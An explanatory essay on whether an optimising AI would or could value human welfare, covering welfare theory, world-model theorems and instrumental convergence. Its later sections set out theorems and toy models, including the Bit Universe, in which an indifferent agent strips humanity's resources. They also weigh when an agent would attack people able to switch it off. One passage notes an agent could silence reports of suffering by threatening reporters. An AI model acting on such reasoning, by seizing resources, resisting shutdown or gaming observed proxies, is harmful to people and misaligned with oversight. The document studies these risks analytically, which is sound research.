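# Would an optimiser compute the value of human welfare, and could it?

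## What it means for an optimiser to compute human welfare

An optimiser is a system that chooses its actions to make some quantity, called its objective, as large as possible. The objective may be a company's profit, the score in a game, or the number of calculations a bank of machines completes. It may or may not include human welfare, which is how well people's lives go for them. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked what it would take for such a system to put a value on human welfare and choose accordingly, and whether any real system can do this.

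Suppose an agent controls a planet with a civilisation on it. It can keep the civilisation going, rebuild the planet as computing machinery, or leave and set up somewhere else. Its objective is the amount of computation it gets done over the next thousand years. To choose, it needs a world model: an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes and what each action would do to it. The model will rarely give one certain future. It gives several, each with a probability, and the agent averages their values using the probabilities as weights. That average is the expected utility of the action:

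EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is an action, s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of outcome s if the agent does a, and U(s) is the value of that outcome under the objective, which decision theorists also call a utility function. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call this the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence. They also point out that behaviour is optimal only relative to an objective, since for any behaviour one can construct an objective that it maximises.

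With some invented figures, in units of computation, the choice looks like this.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 40 for certain | 40 |
| Rebuild | 90% chance of 100, 10% chance of 0 | 90 |
| Leave | 50% chance of 150, 50% chance of 10 | 80 |

The agent rebuilds, because keeping the civilisation would mean giving up 90 units to get 40. The 90 units are the opportunity cost of keeping it, which is the value of the best alternative forgone. The economist Lionel Robbins, in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), made this idea the core of rationality, which he defined as "choice with complete awareness of the alternatives rejected".

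People appear in the table only because they run the machines that produce the 40 units. Their value to this agent is instrumental, meaning that they matter only as a means to output. If their engineers could raise output to 95, the agent would keep them, but only until something else could do the same job with fewer resources. A thing has terminal value if the objective itself gives it worth. Suppose the designers add an amount w to the score of any future in which the civilisation survives in good order, and that it survives this way whether the agent keeps the people or leaves. Keeping them then scores 40 + w, leaving scores 80 + w, and rebuilding still scores 90. If w is more than 10, leaving scores highest, so the agent goes elsewhere and leaves the planet alone.

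### Three questions that come apart

The question of whether an agent would "compute the value of humanity" combines three questions. Does the agent represent welfare, meaning that something in its world model tracks how people's lives go? Does welfare affect its choice? Can it estimate welfare well enough to choose between its options?

The agent in the table might predict, person by person, the fear and pain that rebuilding would cause. It would have good reason to do so if frightened people sabotage machinery. It would then represent suffering and estimate it accurately, but its objective has no term for suffering, so the pain would affect its choices only by making sabotage more likely.

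Welfare can also influence the behaviour of an agent that has no concept of it. For example, an agent might track only factory output, on a planet where output drops when workers are ill, hungry or grieving. It would learn which policies keep output up, and many of those would also keep people well. But welfare influences the agent only while it correlates with output, so the agent would treat a drug that kept exhausted people working as an improvement.

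An agent that understands what human welfare is and cares about nothing else may still be unable to estimate whether people would fare better over a thousand years with it or without it.

How precise the estimate must be depends on the choice. In the example with w, the agent only needs to know whether the civilisation is worth more than 10. An estimate of 1,000, give or take 900, is very imprecise but good enough, because even the low end of 100 is above 10. Choosing between two constitutions for the same civilisation could require a much more precise estimate.

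### Knowing a value and acting on it

In the formula, learning improves P, the agent's predictions, but doesn't change U, its objective. An agent can therefore know about welfare without caring about it. The exception is an objective that refers to something the agent has to find out, such as what these people would want on reflection. Learning about people then changes how the agent ranks its options, but only because the objective already referred to them.

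In a note added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), denies that he or MIRI ever argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He writes that the complexity of those values matters for what it takes to get such a system to want them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful about present systems but makes the same distinction. It argues that early training on human writing plausibly gives these systems human-like concepts of honesty and helpfulness, but that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it.

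Some dispute the split between knowing about welfare and caring about it, holding that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to see that certain ends are not worth pursuing. Others observe that present AI systems get their goals from training, not from a fixed utility function that someone writes down. The second point has some force, because in a trained system concepts and motives develop together and may influence each other. But it doesn't establish that knowing leads to caring, which has to be investigated system by system.

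Psychopathy is the usual human example of a gap between knowing what is right and acting on it, but the evidence is mixed. One explanation that *Rational, emotional, or both?* reviews is that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports the finding in its title, though earlier experiments on moral dilemmas had given contradictory results. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated judgements about causing emotional distress from judgements about causing physical harm, which standard dilemmas do not do, and found that psychopathy does affect moral judgement. Some of the deficit may therefore lie in the judgement itself. A gap between knowing and acting is possible in people, but these studies do not isolate a pure case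 of it.

### Why welfare is harder to measure than temperature

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, so the trouble begins earlier than it does with temperature or mass. Two people who disagree about the temperature of a room can read a thermometer, and if they distrust it, they can check it against melting ice. Masses add, so two one-kilogram weights balance a two-kilogram one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful for getting something else. Hedonists say this is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say it includes such things as knowledge and friendship, whether or not these bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

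The accounts of welfare would disagree if the agent rebuilt the planet as a machine that kept every inhabitant in a delightful but entirely false life. This is a version of the "experience machine" that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. A simple hedonist must count the change as a gain, perhaps an enormous one. On a desire theory it is probably a loss, because someone who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write it, and on the machine they never do. Many people share Nozick's revulsion at the machine. Hedonists answer that pleasure can explain this revulsion, because people who value activities for their own sake enjoy them more. The encyclopedia warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case.

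Desire theories also face counterexamples. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. If having more satisfied desires makes a life better, anyone offered the drug should take it. An optimiser following that rule could raise welfare by creating desires that are easy to satisfy. Theorists respond by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or those a fully informed person would have. These versions still imply that counting blades of grass would be best for John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who wants to do that above all else even when fully informed. Objective-list theories avoid this problem, but they imply that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it.

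Even after settling on an account of welfare, someone still has to calculate it. Jeremy Bentham set out a procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). One values each pleasure and pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, and allows for the chance that more of the same, or the opposite, will follow. One then works out the balance of pleasure and pain for each person affected and adds up the results. Bentham meant this as a standard for actual reasoning to approach, and did not expect anyone to go through it all before every judgement. He thought ordinary practice already conformed to it, and gave the price of land as his example. Buyers do pay more for land they will hold for longer, with more certainty, or sooner. But the example leaves out intensity, which is the hardest of these quantities to observe. Bentham admitted that the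 intensity of the pleasures the land will yield "is never thought of", since it depends on what each owner will do with it.

William Stanley Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, used Bentham's scheme to treat pleasure and pain as magnitudes in economics. Robbins then objected to comparing satisfaction between people. If we disagree about whether A prefers bread to some alternative at a given price, we can ask A or watch what A chooses. But no test can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Both may claim the greater satisfaction, and a blood test would not measure it. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste. We could not refute him. Robbins concluded that the familiar argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total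 satisfaction has no scientific foundation.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive a numerical utility scale from a person's choices between gambles, but the zero and the unit of that scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Whether a policy raises the sum of two people's utilities can therefore depend on the units chosen. Suppose A gains 3 units on A's scale and B loses 1 unit on B's, so the sum rises by 2. If B's unit is made a tenth of the size, B loses 10 and the sum falls by 7, although A and B would still make all the same choices.

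*Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* reports that most economists came to accept Robbins's position, but argues against it on grounds of common sense. People compare one another's welfare all the time, and a rule against doing so would forbid saying that someone on fire is worse off than someone with a mild headache. Robbins's claim was narrower than such a rule. According to an article in Mises Wire, his 1938 comment on the subject held that these comparisons rest on a convention or an ethical judgement, not that they are meaningless. If he was right, better sensors would not show the agent on the planet how to weigh one person's welfare against another's, so its objective would have to specify the weights.

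The computation would also need a rule for combining different people's welfare. Suppose two people have welfare of 10 and 1 under one plan, and 5 and 5 under another. Simple addition ranks the first plan higher, 11 to 10. A rule that gives priority to the worse off, such as adding the square roots, ranks the second higher, about 4.5 to 4.2. Robbins also pointed out that calculating a total does not establish that anyone should increase it, so we still have to ask whether welfare affects the optimiser's choice at all.

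### The agent with limited information and computation

Bentham had treated the labour of calculation as a practical nuisance, but Herbert Simon made it the starting point of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The "economic man" of textbook theory attaches a value to every possible outcome, ranks them all consistently and knows the probabilities, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in any complex choice. Group decisions were harder still, because the pay-off becomes a list with an entry for each member, and the members disagree about which list is better. Simon thought no theory had dealt with this satisfactorily.

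Simon's alternative, now usually called a bounded agent, was a chooser with the information and computing power that organisms actually have. It sets a level that counts as good enough, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches that level. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. Simon tried the method on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight a side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked only for clearly winning positions.

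Simon doubted that the textbook account of optimising could be saved by having the agent think only for as long as further thought is worth the effort, because the agent does not generally know how much effort that will take either. In his example of a house sale, the best price to hold out for today equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting, and working that out requires virtually complete knowledge of the odds on every later offer. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts.

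Ortega and colleagues give a logical reason why finding a good enough option takes so much less computation than finding the best one. Whether an option is good enough depends only on that option, but whether it is the best depends on all the others too. With a million options of no known structure, finding the best takes a million evaluations. Their satisficing procedure evaluates only a small sample, and its performance does not depend on the number of options, provided the proportion of good ones stays the same.

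This work led to the standard objection that no real agent has the information or the computation to assess human welfare. To choose by expected welfare, an agent needs the outcomes, their probabilities and their values for everyone affected. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its environment must be smaller than the environment, and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) builds the same constraint into a formal model in which the environment always has more capacity than any agent it contains. Exact maximisation of expected utility is also intractable outside restricted classes of problem, and Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the relevant knowledge is scattered among the people concerned.

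The objection is very strong against an exact assessment of welfare. To rule out a merely serviceable one, it also needs the premise that too few futures are easy to recognise as good or bad. Simon's chess experiment indicates why, since his shortcut works only if a player can recognise a significant share of the won positions as won. Some futures for a planet, such as the death of everyone on it, are as easy to recognise as a checkmate. Whether enough of the others are is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between decisions.

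## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of human welfare

An agent can recognise a future as good or bad for people only if something inside it tracks how people fare. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, seems to guarantee that a capable agent will meet this condition. According to the theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If "model" is taken in its everyday sense, an agent that keeps a planet's factories running smoothly must contain a model of the people who work in them.

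Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's proof makes several strong assumptions and shows only that an agent which minimises the unpredictability of its environment follows a deterministic policy, meaning a fixed rule from states to actions. Conant and Ashby count this rule as the model, but it could assign the same action to every state, like a heater that is permanently on.

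### What the 2025 theorem proves

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a different theorem, about agents that are good at many tasks. The theorem applies when the agent's environment is a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states, a finite set of at least two actions, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees the current state in full.

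The agent pursues goals that someone gives it, rather than a reward built into the environment. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple ones, and the length of the sequence is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

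The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. If the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem holds regardless of the agent's training or internal design.

An outsider can work out the transition probabilities just by seeing how such an agent responds to different goals. Suppose a town has an outbreak of fever, and if the agent sends doctors, the outbreak is over a week later with probability p = 0.7. The outsider doesn't know p. Outbreaks recur, so the agent can try this many times. The outsider gives it a goal that amounts to a bet on the next ten attempts. The agent can meet the goal by pressing the left button and then getting at most k successes, or by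 pressing the right button and then getting more than k. It can't change how well doctors work, so it does best by pressing the button for the likelier result.

The outsider repeats the question with k rising from 0 to 10. At low k the better bet is "more than k", and at high k it is "at most k". Around the point where they change over, the chances are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
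|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

A perfect agent switches at k = 7, which is the median number of successes. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7 for p. The estimate matches p exactly only by luck, since the agent would also switch at 7 if p were 0.68.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 has more latitude. It may take the worse bet at k = 7, because 38% is just over 0.6 times 62%, but not at k = 6, because 35% is less than 0.6 times 65%. So it switches at 7 or 8, and the outsider's estimate is 0.7 or 0.8.

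Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ always satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the button adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. With δ = 0.4 the error is then at most 0.19, and with a perfect agent at most 0.14. Using a hundred times as many attempts makes the bound ten times smaller. Greater depth can offset a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 needs ten times as many attempts as a perfect one to give the same bound. So even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model, provided its failure rate stays below a fixed limit on very long goals.

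The theorem is least informative about rare events. Suppose an action has a 1-in-2,000 chance of cutting off a town's water, and the agent's longest goals involve 1,000 attempts. The chance of no cut-off in 1,000 attempts is about 61%, so a perfect agent bets on none, just as it would if a cut-off were impossible. The theorem does not cover permanent losses, such as extinction, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

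Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was 0.171 for the least-trained agents on the shortest goals, and 0.031 for the best-trained agents on long ones. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the average failure rate was low. These agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour, but not whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

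"Contain" here means only that the probabilities can be worked out from the agent's choices between goals. Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

Agents that optimise only immediate outcomes don't need a world model. The same paper proves that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants at the next step. If doctors and quarantine work equally well, sending doctors is optimal whether both work 10% of the time or 90%. This exception doesn't apply to the optimiser on the planet, because it plans a thousand years ahead.

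### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but proves a weaker result.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes must therefore assume a failure rate below one half. The error bound is also looser. In the fever example, with δ = 0.2, it rises from 0.16 to 0.37 for ten attempts and from 0.016 to 0.022 for 1,000. The paper also strengthens the original theorem for agents that don't randomise. Bets between just two sequences, such as r successes in a row against s failures in a row, are enough, and the error falls faster as the goals get longer.

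Cifuentes admits that the result for agents with limited sight is odd. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is, because the goals still refer to the true states. After pressing a button, an agent that moves at random will sooner or later reach the town and send doctors the required number of times, though it may never find out that it has succeeded. The only real decision is which bet to take, and the agent needs the probability to choose correctly.

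If the goals refer to what the agent observes, the theorem no longer holds. This matters for welfare because no one observes other people's suffering directly. An agent needs information about suffering to be good at the goal "people stop suffering", but it may need only information about reports to be good at the goal "reports of suffering stop". It could achieve the second goal by threatening the people who make the reports.

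Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also considers agents that observe only part of their environment, but uses bets on future observations and assumes only that the agent does well on average. The agent's memory must then distinguish two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets. For instance, two towns may both report no new cases today, although one took in sick travellers last week. Even-odds bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half, so recovering the probability itself takes bets at many different odds. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this work to agents that aren't told which task they face, so whatever they know about the world must be in their memory of what has happened to them.

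### What the model has to be about

All these theorems concern the states or observations used to describe the environment. If the states of the planet are levels of power use and factory output, an agent can be perfect at every goal defined in those terms and contain nothing about people. If the states give the position of every atom, they include everything that happens in people's bodies and brains, but the agent would still need a rule for working out from the atoms how well someone's life is going. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree on every prediction about Nozick's experience machine and still disagree about that rule.

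Many judgements of harm depend on what would have happened to the same individual under a different action, and Nayebi proves that even perfect transition probabilities do not in general determine this. Suppose half of all patients recover if the agent gives them a drug, and half recover if it doesn't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The probabilities are the same in both cases. An agent that is supposed to avoid harming anyone has to distinguish between them, though an agent that only adds up recoveries does not.

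The 2025 theorem applies to an agent that is good at pursuing any goal up to a certain depth, including goals about people. The optimiser on the planet has only one objective, and may not need to model anything that doesn't affect that objective.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Many planning methods repeatedly calculate

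r(s, a) + γ × E[v(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, E is the average over the next states the model predicts, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same result for every policy and every value function v that the agent will use. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can then swap one model for the other without any change in its results.

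Suppose an order to work overtime leaves the workforce miserable with probability 0.9 and content with probability 0.1. If later output is 100 either way, a model with the two probabilities reversed is just as good for planning. If miserable workers produce only 60, the true average is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64, while the reversed model gives 96, so the agent can no longer use it. But the agent still doesn't have to represent misery, because a model in which overtime always leads to some other state with an output of 64 would give the same average.

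MuZero, a game-playing system that DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known example of this approach. It combines a learned model with a search through possible moves, and Grimm and colleagues interpret the model as needing only to support predictions of value and of which moves to make. In their experiments on small control tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better decisions than models trained to predict the next state, especially when they had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, notes that classical methods ignore what the model is for, and so may model irrelevant parts of the environment.

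Later work keeps the idea that a model can be partial. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), including Richens, prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents able to carry out a set of intentions given in words must have a partial world model. In their tests with tabletop robots, partial models that left out actions unlikely to succeed led to higher rewards than full ones. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls a representation "control sufficient" if it lets an agent perform as well as it could with its full history. A representation could be control sufficient for running factories and contain nothing about whether the workers are happy, if their happiness never affects output.

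This is compatible with the 2025 theorem. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and value functions leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. The bets in the 2025 theorem have a similar effect, because each one tests a particular transition. Unlike an agent with a narrow objective, an agent that must be ready for any goal cannot ignore most of the world.

So the answer depends on how people's lives affect what the agent is trying to do. A general-purpose assistant that people can ask to plan a famine relief effort or look after a patient is much closer to the agent in the theorem than the optimiser on the planet is, but the theorem applies to it only if it is competent at long goals about people's condition.

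### From predicting people to knowing what is good for them

An agent that has to predict people has a good reason to represent their preferences. Suppose it has a record of when everyone crosses a bridge, and then the bridge closes. From the record alone, it would predict that people will keep coming to the bridge, but if it represents them as wanting to get to work and believing that the ferry goes there, it can predict that they will take the ferry. Representing preferences and beliefs helps an agent predict behaviour in new situations, and there would be many of those if the agent took control of the planet.

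Inverse reinforcement learning is an established way to infer the goal that would explain an agent's behaviour, given a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as the missing counterpart, a way to infer the model of the environment from the agent's behaviour and goal.

The argument makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that such an agent would represent preferences. To decide how many ferries to run, the agent may need only a formula relating passenger numbers to fares, with no individual's preferences in it. Behaviour is also ambiguous. Someone who goes to work every day may love the job or may be afraid of going hungry, and the two explanations predict the same behaviour until food becomes free. Richens and colleagues cite a result that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a goal only from optimal behaviour in several environments. People don't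 behave optimally, so the agent would also have to separate what they want from their mistakes in pursuing it.

Even if the agent manages all this, preferences can differ from welfare, as they do in addiction. A smoker buys a packet every day, pays more when the price goes up, and walks a long way if the nearest shop is closed. A strong preference for cigarettes is the simplest explanation of this behaviour, and it predicts the purchases well. But the smoker may get little pleasure from smoking, wish the craving would go away, and be dying from smoking. An agent that measured welfare by the strength of preferences would conclude that free cigarettes were one of the best things it could provide.

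Desire theorists can answer this as they answer Parfit's drug example, by counting only the desires that a fully informed person would have, such as the smoker's wish to quit. A better model of the smoker would include that wish, since it explains the nicotine patches and the failed attempts to give up. But the craving and the wish to quit both help to predict what the smoker does, and predictive accuracy doesn't show which matters more to the smoker's good. If the smoker gives in to the craving on most days, a model built for prediction will give the craving more weight.

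Some preferences aren't about the person's own life. A parent may give up sleep, money and health for a child, and a donor may care about strangers they will never meet. The agent can predict what these people do by representing what they want, but satisfying those preferences may leave them worse off.

A model that predicts people's behaviour over decades would probably contain much more than their preferences. Illness, pain, regret and loneliness all affect what people do, so an agent that left them out would make worse predictions. An agent that also had an account of welfare could probably use this information to make a fair estimate of how well someone's life was going, but it could predict what that person would do next without making the estimate.

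## A formal model of an agent and the region humans occupy

An agent could predict people accurately for decades and still have an objective that gives no weight to their lives. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro thought such an agent would be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources, among other things, unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains why, using the example of a robot that only plays chess. Space, time, free energy and matter would help the robot win more games, as they help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people to get them.

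The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. But he noted that expansion may not benefit an agent that lacks cheap technology, or one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach.

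*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the resource part of these informal arguments into theorems. The optimiser on the planet had to choose between rebuilding the planet and leaving it, but an agent in the paper's model can set up elsewhere and strip the planet too.

### Regions, resources and indifference

The universe in the model consists of n separate regions, each with a finite number of possible states. At every step the agent takes one action in each region, and a fixed rule Tᵢ determines what happens there:

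next state of region i = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the region's present state and aᵢ is the agent's action in it. No other region appears in the rule, so events in a mine can't directly affect a town.

The regions are connected only through the agent's resources. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and some actions are possible only in a region that has received the right ones. An action may use up these resources, return them, or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, matter, a technology such as a furnace that turns ore into steel, or the means of reaching a region that the agent can't yet affect.

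The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, and each region adds its own amount to the total:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same number for every state of that region. If people live in such a region, a thriving city there adds the same amount to the agent's total as a lifeless plain would. The agent knows all the rules and chooses the sequence of actions and allocations that leads to the highest total.

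### The three theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it yields no resources beyond those the agent put in. Doing nothing is a null action, and so is repairing a bridge that the agent will never use. They call a series of actions in one region a cheap lunch if no step loses resources and at least one step gains some. Their example is building solar panels, but this doesn't fit the formal definition, because building the panels uses energy at first and only returns it later.

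A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's other plans if it needs only resources that those plans leave free. Three more quantities are enough to state the theorems:

- u is the most the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from region i.
- V is what it can get from the other regions with the resources from a compatible cheap lunch in region i.
- D is the difference between the highest and the lowest value of Uᵢ, so it measures how much the agent cares about region i at most.

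**Theorem 1.** If D = 0 and some optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in region i, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

The agent can add the cheap lunch to the optimal strategy without giving anything up, because its stock of resources never falls below what it would have been, so everything it planned elsewhere is still possible, and its utility doesn't depend on what happens to region i. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will take the resources, because a strategy that leaves them alone may score just as well.

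**Theorem 2.** If D = 0 and V > u, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

When the resources in region i are useful elsewhere, a strategy that takes none of them gets at most u from the other regions, while one that takes the cheap lunch gets V, which is larger. Region i itself adds the same amount either way, so the agent must take something from it to do its best.

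**Theorem 3.** If V > u + D, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

This theorem covers an agent that does care about the people in region i, but only up to a limit. The proof compares the worst case for taking the cheap lunch with the best case for not taking it. If the agent takes it, region i may end up in the state the agent values least, which gives a total of V + min Uᵢ. If the agent takes nothing, region i may end up in the state the agent values most, which gives a total of at most u + max Uᵢ, or equivalently u + D + min Uᵢ. Taking the cheap lunch therefore scores higher whenever V is greater than u + D.

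An agent that satisfies Theorem 2 needs to know what the region can supply and what that supply would do elsewhere, but it doesn't have to work out how well anyone is living. Under Theorem 3, the people's condition enters the total but can't change the decision to take something.

The theorems guarantee at least one non-null action but don't determine how destructive it will be. Buying grain from farmers is a non-null action, since it brings in a new resource, and so is burning down the farm for fuel.

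### The Bit Universe

To see how much the agent would take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a small example, the Bit Universe, in which every way of gaining resources does permanent damage. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can do two things in a region:

- burn one bit that is 0 or 1, which turns it into X for good and yields one unit of energy;
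- spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0.

The agent wants 1s. It multiplies the number of 1s in each region by that region's weight and adds up the results.

Suppose people live in a region that holds 1011 and has weight w, and the agent also controls a factory region that holds 0000 and has weight 1. The agent starts with no energy and has plenty of time. Using the factory region alone, it can burn two bits and spend the energy on turning the other two into 1s, so u = 2. If it instead burns all four bits in the human region, it has enough energy to turn the whole factory region into 1111, so V = 4. The human region is worth at most 4w and at least 0, so D = 4w.

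By Theorem 3, the agent must interfere if 4 > 2 + 4w, in other words if 4w is below 2, or w is below 1/2. The rules are simple enough to find the best strategy for other weights too:

| Weight w | Bits burned in the human region | Human region at the end | 1s in the factory region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | All four | XXXX | 4 | 4 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | The 0 and one of the 1s | 1X1X | 3 | 2w + 3 |
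| Above 1 | None | 1111 | 1 | 4w + 1 |

With w = 0.8, the condition in Theorem 3 doesn't hold, because 4 is less than 2 + 3.2. The agent still burns two of the four human bits and one of its own, and the three units of energy give it three 1s in the factory region. Its total is 4.6, compared with 4.4 if it leaves the human region as it is. So the agent will interfere whenever the condition holds, but it may also interfere when it doesn't.

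When w is above 1, the agent burns two bits of the factory region and spends half the energy on the human region. It still changes 1011 to 1111, which harms the inhabitants if they needed the 0.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a similar result for Bit Universes of any size. If the agent is indifferent to the human region, cares about every other region, and those regions together contain at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, it burns every human bit or all but one. If it left two, it could burn one and use the energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If there were no 0s left elsewhere, it must already have burned a bit in a region it cares about, and would have done better to burn a human bit instead. An agent that cares about the human region leaves at most one 0 there, because with two it could burn one to turn the other into a 1.

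The paper concludes that the agent interferes with the human region whatever its values are, which is slightly too strong. If the human region had started as 1111, an agent with w above 1/2 would not have touched it, because there would be nothing to improve and burning would lose more than it gained. But this exception requires people to already be living in exactly the state the agent wants.

### Energy on Earth and elsewhere

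The theorems apply to the real Earth only if its resources are worth taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that sunlight delivers about 10⁷ joules per square metre of land per day, and that plants and other biomass hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy per square metre. They cite Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, which estimates how fast self-replicating nanorobots could consume the biosphere.

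The sunlight supplies about 3 kilowatt-hours a day, and the biomass holds about 28 kilowatt-hours in total. Burning everything that grows on a piece of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Over the thousand years that the optimiser on the planet plans for, the sunlight adds up to more than 36,000 times the biomass. The land is therefore more useful for collecting sunlight than for its biomass, and an agent that covered it with solar panels would end farming there without taking any action aimed at people.

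One reply, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, is that powerful agents will leave humanity alone because space has far more resources than Earth. They accept that computers may be easier to cool in space and that sunlight may be easier to collect in the asteroid belt, but an agent can take those resources and Earth's as well. Showing that it would spare Earth requires showing that stripping the biosphere would use more resources than it yields. They find that hard to believe because people already get a surplus from the biosphere with much cruder tools.

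The argument also requires that the agent can still use extra energy after taking what is available elsewhere. Suppose the Bit Universe has a third region with four bits and weight 0. The agent can burn those bits and fill the factory region with 1s, so u rises to 4. Burning the human bits can't raise the total any further, and Theorem 2 no longer applies. An agent with w = 0 may or may not burn them, since both choices score the same, but even a tiny positive w would make it keep three 1s in the human region.

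Abundance elsewhere can therefore protect people if the objective has a ceiling and the agent can reach it without them. An objective such as doing as much computation as possible has no obvious ceiling. Bostrom argues that even a modest ceiling may not help. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check its count, because each check makes success slightly more certain. This assumes that using extra resources sacrifices nothing the agent values. With a small sacrifice, or a small w, it would eventually stop. It takes a separate calculation to find how much an agent with access to other stars would give up by sparing Earth.

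### What the proofs assume

The agent in the model knows exactly what every action will do, so it never tries to take something and fails. Suppose that w = 0 but the people can fight back. An attack succeeds with probability p and gives the agent four 1s. If it fails, the people switch the agent off and it gets none. They also offer to burn two of their own bits and hand over the energy, which is enough for three 1s in the factory region. The attack is worth 4p on average, so it beats the deal only if p is above 0.75. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues more generally that an AI that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, has both a lower chance of success and less motive to try.

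Some had argued that powerful systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept part of this argument. In their model, an agent trades as long as trading gains it more than force would. They think it is reasonable to expect trade only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

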